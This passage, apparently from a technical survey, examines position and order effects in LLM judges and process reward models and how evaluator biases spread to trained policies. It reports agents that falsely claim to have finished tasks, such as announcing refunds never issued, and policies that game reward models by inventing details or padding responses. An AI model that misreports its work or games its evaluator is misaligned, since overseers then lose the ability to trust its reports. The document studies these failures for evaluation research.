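The study measured the effect as |r − r*|, where r is the original score and r* is the score after the cut, so a change between 0.9 and 0.6 counts as 0.3 in either direction. The main test used a small process reward model from Skywork and 32 solutions to each question. Removing the question changed the scores least. Removing the second half of the steps often changed them more than removing the first half, and leaving only the final answer changed them most.

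This result contradicts the claim that only the conclusion counts. If that were true, deleting the steps would leave the score unchanged and |r − r*| would be zero. But the result doesn't show that the steps count for more than the answer, because the last cut removes the most text and a bare answer is probably unlike anything in the model's training data.

A large |r − r*| can also leave the ranking unchanged. If the scores of two solutions fall from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.2, each changes by 0.4 but the same solution stays ahead. So Xu and colleagues also compared the rankings before and after a cut, using Spearman's rank correlation. Removing the question changed the ranking least, and removing the first half of the steps changed it much more.

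They then used the shortened inputs for best-of-N selection. The table shows how often the selected solution had the right answer, averaged over four benchmarks. The first three models are process reward models, and the last gives one score to the whole solution. The Skywork models chose among 16 solutions and the Llama models among eight.

| Reward model | No selection | Full input | No question | No first half | No second half |
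|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| Skywork 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 65.5% |
| Llama 8B, process | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 29.7% |
| Llama 8B, whole solution | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.6% |

(The 65.5% for Skywork 7B is the average of the four benchmark scores in the paper, which prints 64.5%.)

Both Llama models still did much better than no selection when the second half of each solution, including the final answer, was removed. The process model kept about 60% of its gain and the other model kept 75%. The early steps must therefore contain a good deal of information about whether a solution will succeed, as Qi and colleagues also found with preference labels.

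For the three process reward models, removing the second half lowered performance by about one point more than removing the first. This difference is small, and it reversed for both Skywork models when they chose among only four solutions. Xu and colleagues report no best-of-N results for final answers alone, which would most directly test whether the conclusion is enough.

The scoring method also favors the end of a solution, because for the process reward models it uses only the final step's score. After the second half is cut, the score comes from a middle step, where the model is judging unfinished work, whereas cutting the first half leaves the same final step in place. The Llama model that scores whole solutions avoids this problem, and the two cuts have about the same effect on it.

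The Llama models did worst when Xu and colleagues paired each solution with the wrong question. Accuracy fell to 24.0% and 23.2%, slightly below the accuracy with no selection. So these models' rankings do depend on whether a solution fits its question, even though the models can rank solutions fairly well without seeing the question.

### Turning step scores into one score

How much the conclusion counts also depends on the method for combining the step scores. Here are three invented solutions to the same problem, with the winner under each method in bold:

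| Solution | Step scores | Last step | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | **0.9** | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.29** |
| C | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.8** | 0.26 |

Using only the last score gives all the weight to the conclusion, although the model has read the earlier steps and they may affect that score. With this method, Solution A wins despite its doubtful second step.

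If the overall score is the minimum of the step scores, the conclusion affects it only when the conclusion is the lowest-scoring step. Halving the last step's score halves B's overall score but leaves A's unchanged, because A's second step still scores lower.

When the step scores are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the total, so the conclusion counts as much as any other step. Each extra step with a score below 1 also lowers the total, which is why B scores higher than C. C has no weak step, but it has six steps instead of four.

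The length penalty can reward a solution for omitting a step. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) removed logically necessary steps from solutions and compared the product of the step scores with their geometric mean, which corrects for the number of steps. In all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, these deletions changed the selected solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean.

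No method of combining step scores is best for every model. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the maximum did poorly and the mean did slightly better than the minimum. It still adopted the minimum, on the grounds that a single error invalidates a proof. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) chose the last score over the product based on a very small difference. When one small language model wrote the solutions, average accuracy was 40.7% with the last score and 40.6% with the product.

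This may be partly because step scores mean different things in different models. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that when training labels come from sampled continuations, a step's score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. If that chance is 50% at each of four steps, the solution still has a 50% chance, but multiplying the scores would give 6%. The last score is then the sensible choice because it is based on the whole solution. If the labels mark whether each step is sound, the product or the minimum of the scores makes more sense.

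The results fit this only partly. One model trained on labels from continuations reached 65.4% in best-of-8 selection with the last score and 64.3% with the product. A model trained on human labels did better with the minimum (65.6%) than with the last score (64.7%). But three other models trained on labels from continuations did slightly better with the product than with the last score. When a larger model wrote the solutions, the first model also no longer did better with the last score.

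### The lowest score on the final step

Even the minimum score can become a judgment of the conclusion if the final step usually scores lowest, because the minimum is then the final step's score. Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team found that the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions for EurusPRM-Stage1, EurusPRM-Stage2, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B. The share was much lower for the team's own two models.

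Zhang and colleagues call this a shift from judging the process to judging the outcome. The 40% figure alone is weak evidence of that shift because it combines solutions with right and wrong answers. A low score on a wrong final answer is correct, and a model that estimates the chance of success should give its lowest score there, since no chance is left. The worrying case is a solution that contains a faulty step but reaches the right answer.

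They also tested that case on 521 such solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B found the error in 14% of them, Skywork-PRM-7B in 17% and EurusPRM-Stage2 in 21%. The Qwen team's models found it in 56% (7B) and 66% (72B). These percentages count every solution equally. Zhang and colleagues instead average over four datasets. This raises Skywork-PRM-7B to 28%, because one dataset with only seven solutions gets a quarter of the weight.

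They blame the shift on best-of-N evaluation, which developers commonly use to compare process reward models. It counts only whether the selected solution has the right answer. A model that marks down a right answer because of a faulty step can lose points for doing its job, so developers who optimize for this test will tend to keep models that judge the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7B model on labels from three sources:

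| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. A developer who looked only at best-of-8 accuracy would choose the labels that produced the worst error detector. But the best-of-8 results are within a point of each other, and a plain majority vote among the eight answers beat all three with 66.2%.

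The experiment also doesn't show that best-of-N evaluation caused the shift. Labels from continuations depend on final answers, so they might push a model toward judging outcomes even without best-of-N evaluation.

For their own models, Zhang and colleagues first labeled each step using eight continuations, marking it wrong only if none reached the right answer. A language model then checked each solution step by step, and they kept only the solutions where both methods agreed on the location of the error. In a trial on the 860,000 solutions, they kept about 40%. The resulting 7B model scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8 selection, so a model can improve at finding errors without getting worse at picking right answers.

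*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Qwen 7B model accepted 95% of correct steps on PRMBench but caught only 31% of incorrect ones. The paper attributes such leniency partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a widely used set of human labels, 73% of steps are correct although only 14% of complete solutions are, so a model can do well in training by approving most steps.

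### When should the conclusion count for more?

A wrong final answer is an error even when the steps before it are good. If an engineer calculates the load on a beam correctly but writes down the wrong figure, the builder still gets a wrong figure. A careful reader would want an evaluator to mark this down heavily.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) studies judges that only have to decide whether a final answer is correct. Faulty reasoning is evidence that the answer is wrong, but not proof, so a judge that rejects every answer with flawed reasoning would reject some correct ones.

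Judging mainly by the conclusion is a mistake when the method also matters. Suppose a student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the sixes and gets 1/4, the correct answer. Crossing out the fives in 15/54 also gives 1/4, but that answer is wrong. An evaluator that gives the first solution full marks rewards a method that fails on other fractions. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this fault among the biases in LLM judges as "fallacy oversight".

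Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for a simplified evaluator that either passes or fails each solution. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions are sound, and the evaluator passes all of these and half of the rest. As N grows, the chance that best-of-N selects a sound solution approaches

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%

and never goes higher. An evaluator with the opposite fault, which fails some sound solutions but never passes an unsound one, doesn't have this ceiling. It only needs more samples before it finds one to pass.

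### Agents that claim to have finished

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by using tools, such as a booking system. It usually ends with a message describing what it did. That message may not match the record of its actions, and a judge that relies on the message will then approve work the agent didn't do.

*VeriCUA* (2026), which presents a system for checking the work of computer-using agents, reports several such cases. In one, a user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three clips. Two other judges marked the task as done, while VeriCUA found the clips in the machine's stored files. In another, the agent recommended a park, although a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer one. Two of three judges accepted the answer.

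Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents make false claims of this kind and whether judges notice. The main data came from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks that checks the final state of a database. In 616 of 1,730 failed attempts, the agent ended by claiming success, for example by announcing a refund it had never issued.

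Five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then tried to tell false successes from real ones. Advani scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. Given the full record, the judges scored between 0.48 and 0.58, and the best result under any prompt was 0.64.

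That best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. But averaged over the five judges, removing the message raised the score only from 0.53 to 0.56, which suggests that trust in the closing claim was not the whole problem. The judges mostly failed to work out from the record whether the task was complete, even though a simple classifier trained on word patterns reached 0.83 on unseen tasks.

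In a smaller experiment, Advani took attempts in which the agent had admitted failure and had GPT-4o rewrite only the final message as a confident report of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 attempts (24%). The closing claim alone can therefore decide the verdict, but in most cases it didn't. The experiment doesn't show a position effect, because it didn't test the same false claim earlier in the record.

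Advani also reports poor results on AppWorld, where agents work with simulated personal apps. The best judge scored 0.54, but that figure is hard to interpret. Both groups in that test had failed, and the judges only had to say whether the task was complete, so a perfect judge would have had no reason to rate the two groups differently.

Judges can also make the opposite mistake of checking the steps but not the conclusion. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. In 200 of these runs, the fault didn't change the agent's final reply, for example when the agent issued a refund without checking eligibility first. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that was given only the request and the reply couldn't distinguish these runs from the correct ones. The same model flagged all 200 and none of 100 correct runs when it was told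 to check every step.

The judge's instructions mattered as well as what it could see. In a later test, the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply. Its flag rate was 69 points higher on faulty runs than on the matching correct ones. When it was told to check each step, the difference was 100 points.

In another 50 runs, Mohammadi added an invented promise to the reply. The judge that checked every step flagged only nine of these runs, and eight of the nine used the same sentence about a voucher. One reply claimed that the agent had canceled a subscription, but the record showed no cancellation. The judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and approved the run with a stated confidence of 0.92.

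## Why do position effects arise?

The order of a language model's input can affect its output only through two parts of the architecture, causal attention and position encoding. When researchers changed both, the order of two answers could no longer affect a judge's verdict. But the architecture alone doesn't determine which position a judge favors. That seems to depend largely on training. The causes of position effects within a single response are less certain, and most of the evidence is correlational.

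### Causal attention and position encoding

In each layer of a language model, attention updates the vector at every token by mixing in information from other tokens, using weights that add up to 1. Nearly all current language models use causal attention, which lets a token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. If a judge's prompt puts answer A before answer B, the vectors for B can hold information about A, but not the reverse. If the answers are swapped, only the vectors for A can hold information about the other answer.

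Causal attention can also give early text more influence. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each token gives equal weight to itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the first token contributes half of the second token's vector and a third of the last token's. In the second layer, the last token averages all three vectors, so the first token's share of it rises to 61%. After a third layer, that share is 79%. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that in simplified networks made only of attention layers, the share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows.

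Position encoding, which encodes how far apart tokens are, by contrast favors text near the end. The most common kind, rotary position encoding (RoPE), rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on their position. As a result, attention tends to fade with distance. A reward model's score and the first word of a judge's output both come from the last token, so text close to that token tends to get more attention.

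Wu and colleagues worked out how the two pulls combine for a position encoding simpler than RoPE, in which attention shrinks by a factor of e^(−m) for each token of distance. With t layers, the most influential token is roughly t / (e^m − 1) places back. If m is 0.1, that is 95 tokens back with 10 layers and 285 with 30, so the most influential token is closer to the start in a deeper network. Attention fades much less with distance under RoPE.

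Real models also have a residual path, which carries each token's vector from one layer to the next and adds attention's output to it. This helps keep each token's information at its own position, which gives the last tokens more influence on the output. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured influence in ten pretrained models by calculating how much a small change to each input token would alter the probability of the predicted next token. Early and late tokens often had more influence than those in the middle. A theory that included only attention had an average error of 0.62 against the measured pattern, where 0 is a perfect match. Adding the residual path cut the error to 0.09.

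Herasimchyk and colleagues also changed the strength of attention relative to the residual path in six models, and their theory predicted the direction of the resulting shift in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that the architecture affects which tokens matter. But the models were predicting ordinary text, mostly in passages of 256 tokens, and the experiment didn't test whether the same pattern changes a judge's verdict.

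### Making answer order irrelevant

The most direct evidence about judges comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Their method, PINE, changes how a trained model processes the two answers, without any further training:

1. The tokens of each answer can draw on the other answer, whichever comes first in the prompt. Within an answer, attention stays causal, so the order of the words still counts.
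2. The model ignores the original positions of the answers. When it updates a token, it places the answer with the higher attention score closer to that token, and it calculates this score without position encoding.

Wang and colleagues proved that if every layer works this way, swapping the answers can't change the output. They tested PINE on RewardBench, where it gave the same accuracy in either order. The table shows accuracy on the reasoning pairs for seven of the judges. The average column is calculated from the two columns before it.

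| Judge | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Average | Random order | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | 42.8% | 62.3% | 52.6% | 54.1% | 61.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
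| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

Wang and colleagues report that PINE improves accuracy on reasoning by 8 to 10 points in most cases, compared with random order. That baseline looks too low. Random order shows each pair in one of the two possible orders, so accuracy should be close to the average of the two, but for four of these judges it is lower than in either fixed order. Compared with that average, PINE gains about 3.5 points for Llama 3 70B and almost nothing for Llama 3 8B, and it loses about 7 points for Qwen 1.5 72B. Even against the paper's own baseline, the gains on the full RewardBench were smaller, at 0.6 to 5.1 points for every judge except Qwen 1.5 72B. PINE also roughly doubled judging time.

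These doubts concern accuracy and don't affect the proof that order stops mattering under PINE. Order affects the verdict through causal attention and position encoding, and PINE removes the effect by changing both. But this doesn't explain why a judge favors the first answer rather than the second.

Blocking all attention between the answers works much less well than PINE. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 55.9% on the reasoning pairs, compared with 73.4% for PINE. The judge apparently needs to attend to one answer while processing the other, so developers can't remove the asymmetry just by keeping the answers separate.

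### How training affects the direction

Qwen 1.5 4B did better when the correct answer came second and Qwen 1.5 110B did better when it came first, although both use causal attention and RoPE. The larger model has more layers, so its bias toward the first answer fits the theory of Wu and colleagues, but the two models also differ in size and training.

*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) ran a swap test on 16 models. Alpaca-13B picked whichever answer came second in both orders on 82% of pairs, and almost never picked the first both times. Vicuna-13B picked the first both times on 32% of pairs and the second on 17%. Both models are fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA, so they share an architecture and a starting point, and their opposite preferences probably come from fine-tuning.

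Xu and colleagues gave the same prompts to all the judges that graded responses against a list of scores, and different judges still favored different places in the list. This is further evidence that the layout of the prompt can't explain the direction of the effect on its own.

Wu and colleagues tested how training data affects position bias in small attention-only networks. Each input had eight labeled items followed by a query, and the network had to return the label of the item that matched the query. When the matching item was equally likely to be in any position during training, the networks still favored early items, and more so with more layers. When it was always first or last, networks with position encoding became better at finding items at both ends than in the middle. The architecture can thus create a position bias even when the training data has none, and the data can change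 that bias. The networks had only a few layers, so the result may not carry over to judges with billions of parameters.

In full-size judges, part of the position bias depends on a few attention heads, the units within each layer that calculate their own attention weights. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, ranked the heads in open judges by their contribution to the bias. Switching off the top heads cut the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark also cut the bias by 51% on others, so the effect isn't specific to one test set.

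### A score from the last token

A standard reward model scores each answer separately, so any position effect must arise within the text it scores. It computes the score from the last token's vector. In the usual training method, the loss depends only on the difference between the final scores of two complete responses (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Lost in the Context*).

Two models could therefore give identical final scores, and so have identical losses, even if one gives sensible scores halfway through and the other gives nonsense. This follows from the loss alone, and it fits Nikulkov's finding that halfway scores were close to chance. Some newer training methods do make partial scores meaningful.

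Reading the score at the last token could also make the ending count for more, because RoPE and the residual path both favor text near that token. This would fit the results of Huang and colleagues, whose reward model detected inserted errors best near the end. But the explanation is still a conjecture, because causal attention favors the start, and a theory that includes both biases can explain either result. A better test would be to train two reward models on the same data, one that reads the score from the last token and one that averages the vectors of all tokens, and compare how they respond to the same error in different places.

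### Attention weight and influence

Attention weights show how strongly the last token draws on each part of the text. Dou and colleagues measured them in a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with human preferences. Between 60% and 89% of the attention, depending on the layer, went to two special tokens, one at the start of the text and one between the response and the conversation before it.

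They conclude that the model pays too little attention to the context, but their figures don't clearly support this. Each fifth of the context received only 0% to 7% of the attention, but the five parts together received 5% to 22%, compared with 6% to 20% for the response. In all but one of the seven groups of layers, the context received at least as much attention as the response.

Dou and colleagues then removed the context progressively from the start and tested whether the model still preferred the right response:

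| Context removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

Removing half of the context had almost no effect, which shows that the model often relies on the response and the last part of the conversation. It doesn't show that the architecture is responsible. In this dataset, the information needed to judge a response was usually near the end of the context, so a model could learn to rely on that part because it was useful. Both responses in a pair also follow the same context, so the context alone can't show which is better.

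The special tokens show why a large attention weight need not mean a large influence. Under causal attention, the first token can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same for every input and carries no information about the response, however much attention it receives. The token after the context can attend to the whole conversation, so attention to it may bring in information from the context indirectly. Influence also depends on what the vectors contain and how later layers use them.

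Mukherjee and Sitaram found a similar problem with a more elaborate measure, which estimates how much each component contributes directly to the verdict. These estimates had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effect of switching each component off, because 82% of the effect they were tracing passed through other components before reaching the output.

Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, removed text from the start of the whole sequence, including the response. Accuracy stayed stable until about 80% was gone, then dropped sharply. Attention to late text also jumped when the model made wrong decisions. Zang argues that causal attention prevents the model from using earlier tokens, but causal attention blocks only later ones. A simpler explanation is that the first 80% is often largely the shared conversation, so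 removing it leaves most of the difference between the two responses intact. The jump in attention is only correlated with wrong decisions, and might result from a difficult pair rather than cause the mistake.

### Human raters

Position effects may also come from order effects in human raters. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024), three to five people compared each pair of model responses and could not call a tie. After their ratings were combined, the second response won 41.6% of comparisons and the first won 36.5%. Most of this gap came from "slightly better" verdicts, which favored the second response in 18.5% of comparisons and the first in 14.8%.

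A bias toward the second response would produce this pattern, since it should matter most in close comparisons. Another possible explanation is that stronger models wrote the second response more often. The paper mentions both explanations, but its data can't distinguish between them because nobody swapped the order of the responses.

Koo and colleagues showed people both orders, using 750 pairs and 75 crowdworkers. The crowdworkers chose the same position both times on 20% of pairs, compared with 32% for Vicuna-13B. Each figure covers only the position, first or second, with the higher rate. The result is weak evidence that people have a position bias. Someone choosing at random would pick the first position both times on about 25% of pairs, and an unbiased reader who preferred the better answer 72% of the time would do so on 20% (0.72 × 0.28). Only a comparison with the rate for the other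 position could reveal a bias.

Even a strong human order effect wouldn't teach a standard reward model to favor the first or second answer, because the model has no information about which one the rater saw first. If the order was random, the effect would just add noise to the labels. But if one chatbot's responses always came second, raters' preference for the second answer would teach the reward model to favor that chatbot's style. A pairwise judge could learn the order preference directly because it processes the answers in order. HelpSteer2-Preference trained a judge of this kind on data that included swapped copies of the pairs, with the labels reversed to match.

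First impressions could affect reward models more directly. If raters make up their minds after the opening, their labels will depend on the quality of the opening, and so will the scores of a reward model trained on those labels. The truncation results of Qi and colleagues are compatible with this conjecture but don't establish it. Researchers could test it by having one group of raters judge complete responses and another judge the same responses with the opening and closing paragraphs swapped, using texts that still make sense after the swap.

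### Close calls

In the model with an order term, a bias toward one position decides more verdicts when the judge detects little difference between the answers. But a small perceived difference doesn't create the bias. Without a bias, verdicts that flip when the answers are swapped would favor the first and second positions equally often.

In practice, most flips usually favor the same position. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that they picked whichever answer came first in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second on 4.2%. The preference for the first position was largest in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) found a similar pattern in three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 that compared summaries. The largest model picked the same position in both orders 18% of the time, the middle one 21% and the smallest 56%. Smaller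 models may detect fewer differences in quality, so position would decide more of their verdicts. They may also have stronger position preferences, and comparing models by size can't separate the two explanations.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed experiments in which language models chose between human-written and model-written texts. Order decided between 8% and 84% of the choices, depending on the model and the kind of text, with a median of 40%. The order effect was about the same whether or not a model was judging its own text, which is what we would expect if it came from a preference for a position. But the preference wasn't always stable. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run of a comparison and 49% of the time in a second run the same day.

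Order doesn't always matter most where a judge is least accurate. Llama 3 70B was more accurate on RewardBench's reasoning pairs than on the full set, yet moving the correct answer from first to second place lowered its accuracy by 7.5 points on reasoning and only 1.5 points overall. The overall drop could be smaller because the model favored the first answer on some kinds of pairs and the second on others, so the effects partly canceled. A cleaner test would keep the same pairs and make one answer steadily worse, for example by adding one factual error at a time, to see whether swapping the answers stops changing the verdict.

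A judge's internal activations may also contain useful evidence that its verdict doesn't reflect. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained simple classifiers on the activations of 50 judges to predict which answer people preferred. On the adversarial pairs in LLMBar, the judges' verdicts were right 45.6% of the time after averaging over both orders, while the classifiers were right 84.6% of the time, or 68.6% with the influence of length and other surface features removed. On JudgeBench, the classifiers found little additional evidence and did no better than the averaged verdicts, at about 55%.

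## How do position effects reach the models trained on these evaluators?

Position effects can reach a trained model through labels, optimization and credit assignment. If a judge favors one position, its labels can teach a reward model the wrong preferences. A policy can then learn to produce whatever its evaluator overvalues, which might include a certain kind of opening or ending. The training algorithm can also give some parts of a response more credit than others, even if the evaluator has no position effect. Experiments support parts of each route, but no published experiment seems to trace a position effect from a learned evaluator into a policy.

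### Labels from a biased judge

In the earlier example, answer A was slightly better than answer B (s = 0.5) and the judge favored the first position (b = 0.8). Suppose A and B are now two chatbots, and a developer has this judge label thousands of pairs of their answers. The table shows how often the labels favor A and the score difference a Bradley-Terry reward model would learn from them.

| Judge and order of answers | Labels that favor A | Learned lead of A over B |
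|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 62% | 0.50 |
| b = 0.8, random order | 61% | 0.43 |
| b = 0.8, A always first | 79% | 1.30 |
| b = 0.8, A always second | 43% | −0.30 |

If the order of the two responses is randomized, the judge's position bias acts like mild noise in the labels. But if the judge favors the first response and the better chatbot's response always comes second, most labels can favor the worse chatbot, and collecting more labels in the same order won't help.

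The reward model would learn from these labels to score chatbot A's style lower, as it would with labels from human raters who favor one position. A policy trained on its scores would then move away from that style, and nothing in the policy's behavior would look like a position effect.

Reward models seem to respond to style of this kind. Fein and colleagues measured how much more likely a response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the response's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for some language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. The experiment doesn't show where these preferences came from, so biased labeling order is only one possible cause.

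People have systematic biases too, and randomizing the order in which a judge sees responses turns most of its order effect into noise. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it treats human labeling errors as random noise that averages out and AI labeling errors as a systematic bias that doesn't shrink with more data.

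Google's researchers faced this problem in 2023, when they trained reward models on labels from PaLM 2. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* reports that the three sizes of PaLM 2 didn't favor the same position. When the largest model picked the same position in both orders of the summaries, it picked the first 94% of the time. The middle and smallest models picked the second 91% and 99% of the time. Based on these figures and how often each model repeated a position, labels from a single order would have favored the first summary about 58% of the time with the largest model, and the second about 77% of the time with the smallest.

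The researchers instead ran every pair in both orders and averaged the two sets of probabilities. In one experiment, the smallest model, which had the strongest order effect, supplied the labels. The reward model trained on those labels agreed with human preferences 66.4% of the time, compared with 74.2% for one trained on the largest model's labels. People still preferred the trained policy's summaries to those of its starting model 68% of the time, close to the 71% with the largest model's labels. So labels from a model with a strong order effect can be used to train a useful policy if the orders are balanced. The researchers didn't test labels from a single order, so it isn't clear how much the averaging helped.

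Current judges also differ widely in how strongly they favor one position. *BayesJudge* estimated the order term at −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a fixed order would distort some judges' labels far more than others'.

Some developers use a pairwise judge's verdicts directly as the reward instead of a separate reward model, so any order effect enters each training update. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested several judges built for this purpose. One of them, RRM-7B, scored 75.8% on an instruction-following test in one order and 29.6% when every pair was reversed. Randomizing the order would remove the position bias, but the average score would be under 53%, barely better than guessing. The paper's own judge, Rubric-ARM, changed little with the order, and its developers also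 randomized the order when collecting rewards. *Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that a judge's position bias can also change while the judge is being trained.

### How optimization amplifies a preference

Suppose adding a closing line to a response raises its reward model score by δ points. If the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model has weight β, the policy that best balances reward and penalty multiplies the starting model's odds of including the line by e^(δ/β).

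In the automated search for biases, the Skywork reward model scored responses about 0.9 points higher when they ended with "Hope this helps!" If 5% of responses had this ending before training and β were 0.5, the ideal policy would use it in 24% of responses. With β = 0.1, it would use it in almost all of them. Real training stops short of this ideal, but the formula shows how a small bonus can make an ending common.

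A small amount of biased data can create such a bonus. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every response containing a list from a preference dataset, then added back a few pairs in which the preferred response had a list and the rejected one was the same text without it. Without the added pairs, the reward model preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. This rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data (about 100 pairs at most), and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%.

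Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on a reward model that gave higher scores to responses with lists and bold text. Ordinary DPO made these formats more common. A repeated version of DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, increased them further. Unlike ordinary DPO, both methods keep generating and scoring new responses during training, so the policy has more chances to learn what scores well. A preference for certain endings could spread to policies in the same way, although this experiment tested format rather than position.

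### Habits that raise the reward but not the quality

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Du and colleagues measured how much of a policy's gain in reward comes from habits that don't improve its responses. They trained Qwen and Llama policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against small reward models from the same two families. The two reward models were equally accurate on unseen pairs. To measure quality separately, Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of two larger Skywork reward models.

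They put both rewards on the same scale and called the difference "rent":

rent = training reward − independent reward

They also calculated the share of the gain in training reward that the independent reward didn't match. If the training reward rises by 2 points and the independent reward by 1, that share is 50%. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the share was 41% to 43% for the Qwen policies and 61% to 66% for the Llama policies. The independent reward leveled off during training but didn't collapse.

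The policies behaved differently depending on which reward model they were trained with. The table shows how often each policy invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and other things, and how often it failed to answer an ordinary factual question.

| Policy | Reward model | Invented details | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
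| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Before training | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident, specific claims. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to signs of diligence, so policies trained on it often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one.

Agreement with users' mistakes followed a different pattern. When a response adopted a wrong answer that the user had suggested, its quality was lower, but its score from either reward model barely changed. The policies' tendency to adopt such answers also changed little during training. Wang and colleagues conclude that training strengthens behaviors the evaluator rewards and leaves faults it doesn't penalize about as common as before.

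If this also applies to position, an evaluator that overlooks something in one place would affect training differently from one that rewards it there. A judge that often misses errors in the middle of a long response might only leave those errors uncorrected, while a reward model that gives extra points for a warning in the last line would train the policy to put warnings there.

### Are the learned habits endings?

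Two of the habits in the study, concluding summaries and lists of external resources, might seem to be evidence about endings. Summaries at first seemed to be over-rewarded in training. Wang and colleagues had a judge describe the differences between paired responses with similar independent rewards but very different training rewards. Summaries came up in 29% of the pairs, and 91% of the descriptions that mentioned one placed it in the response with the higher training reward.

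They then removed individual features from the responses and scored them again. Removing a summary usually lowered the independent reward more than the training reward, so summaries didn't explain the gap between the two. Resource lists accounted for about 5% of the gap under the Llama reward model, and formatting accounted for 35% when both the policy and the reward model were Qwen.

Like the automated search for biases, these tests measure the effect of including a feature, not the effect of its position. A concluding summary comes at the end by definition, but a resource list could go anywhere, and the study didn't move the lists or report their positions.

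The method also can't detect a preference that both rewards share. The two Skywork models chose the winners in the pairs that trained the small reward models, so the small models could have copied the Skywork models' biases. One of the Skywork models is the model that favored "Hope this helps!". If a small reward model picked up that preference, adding the phrase would raise both rewards, and Wang and colleagues' method would count at least some of the increase as real improvement. They did check the independent reward against judges from Google's Gemma family, which agreed with it on 85% to 86% of pairs.

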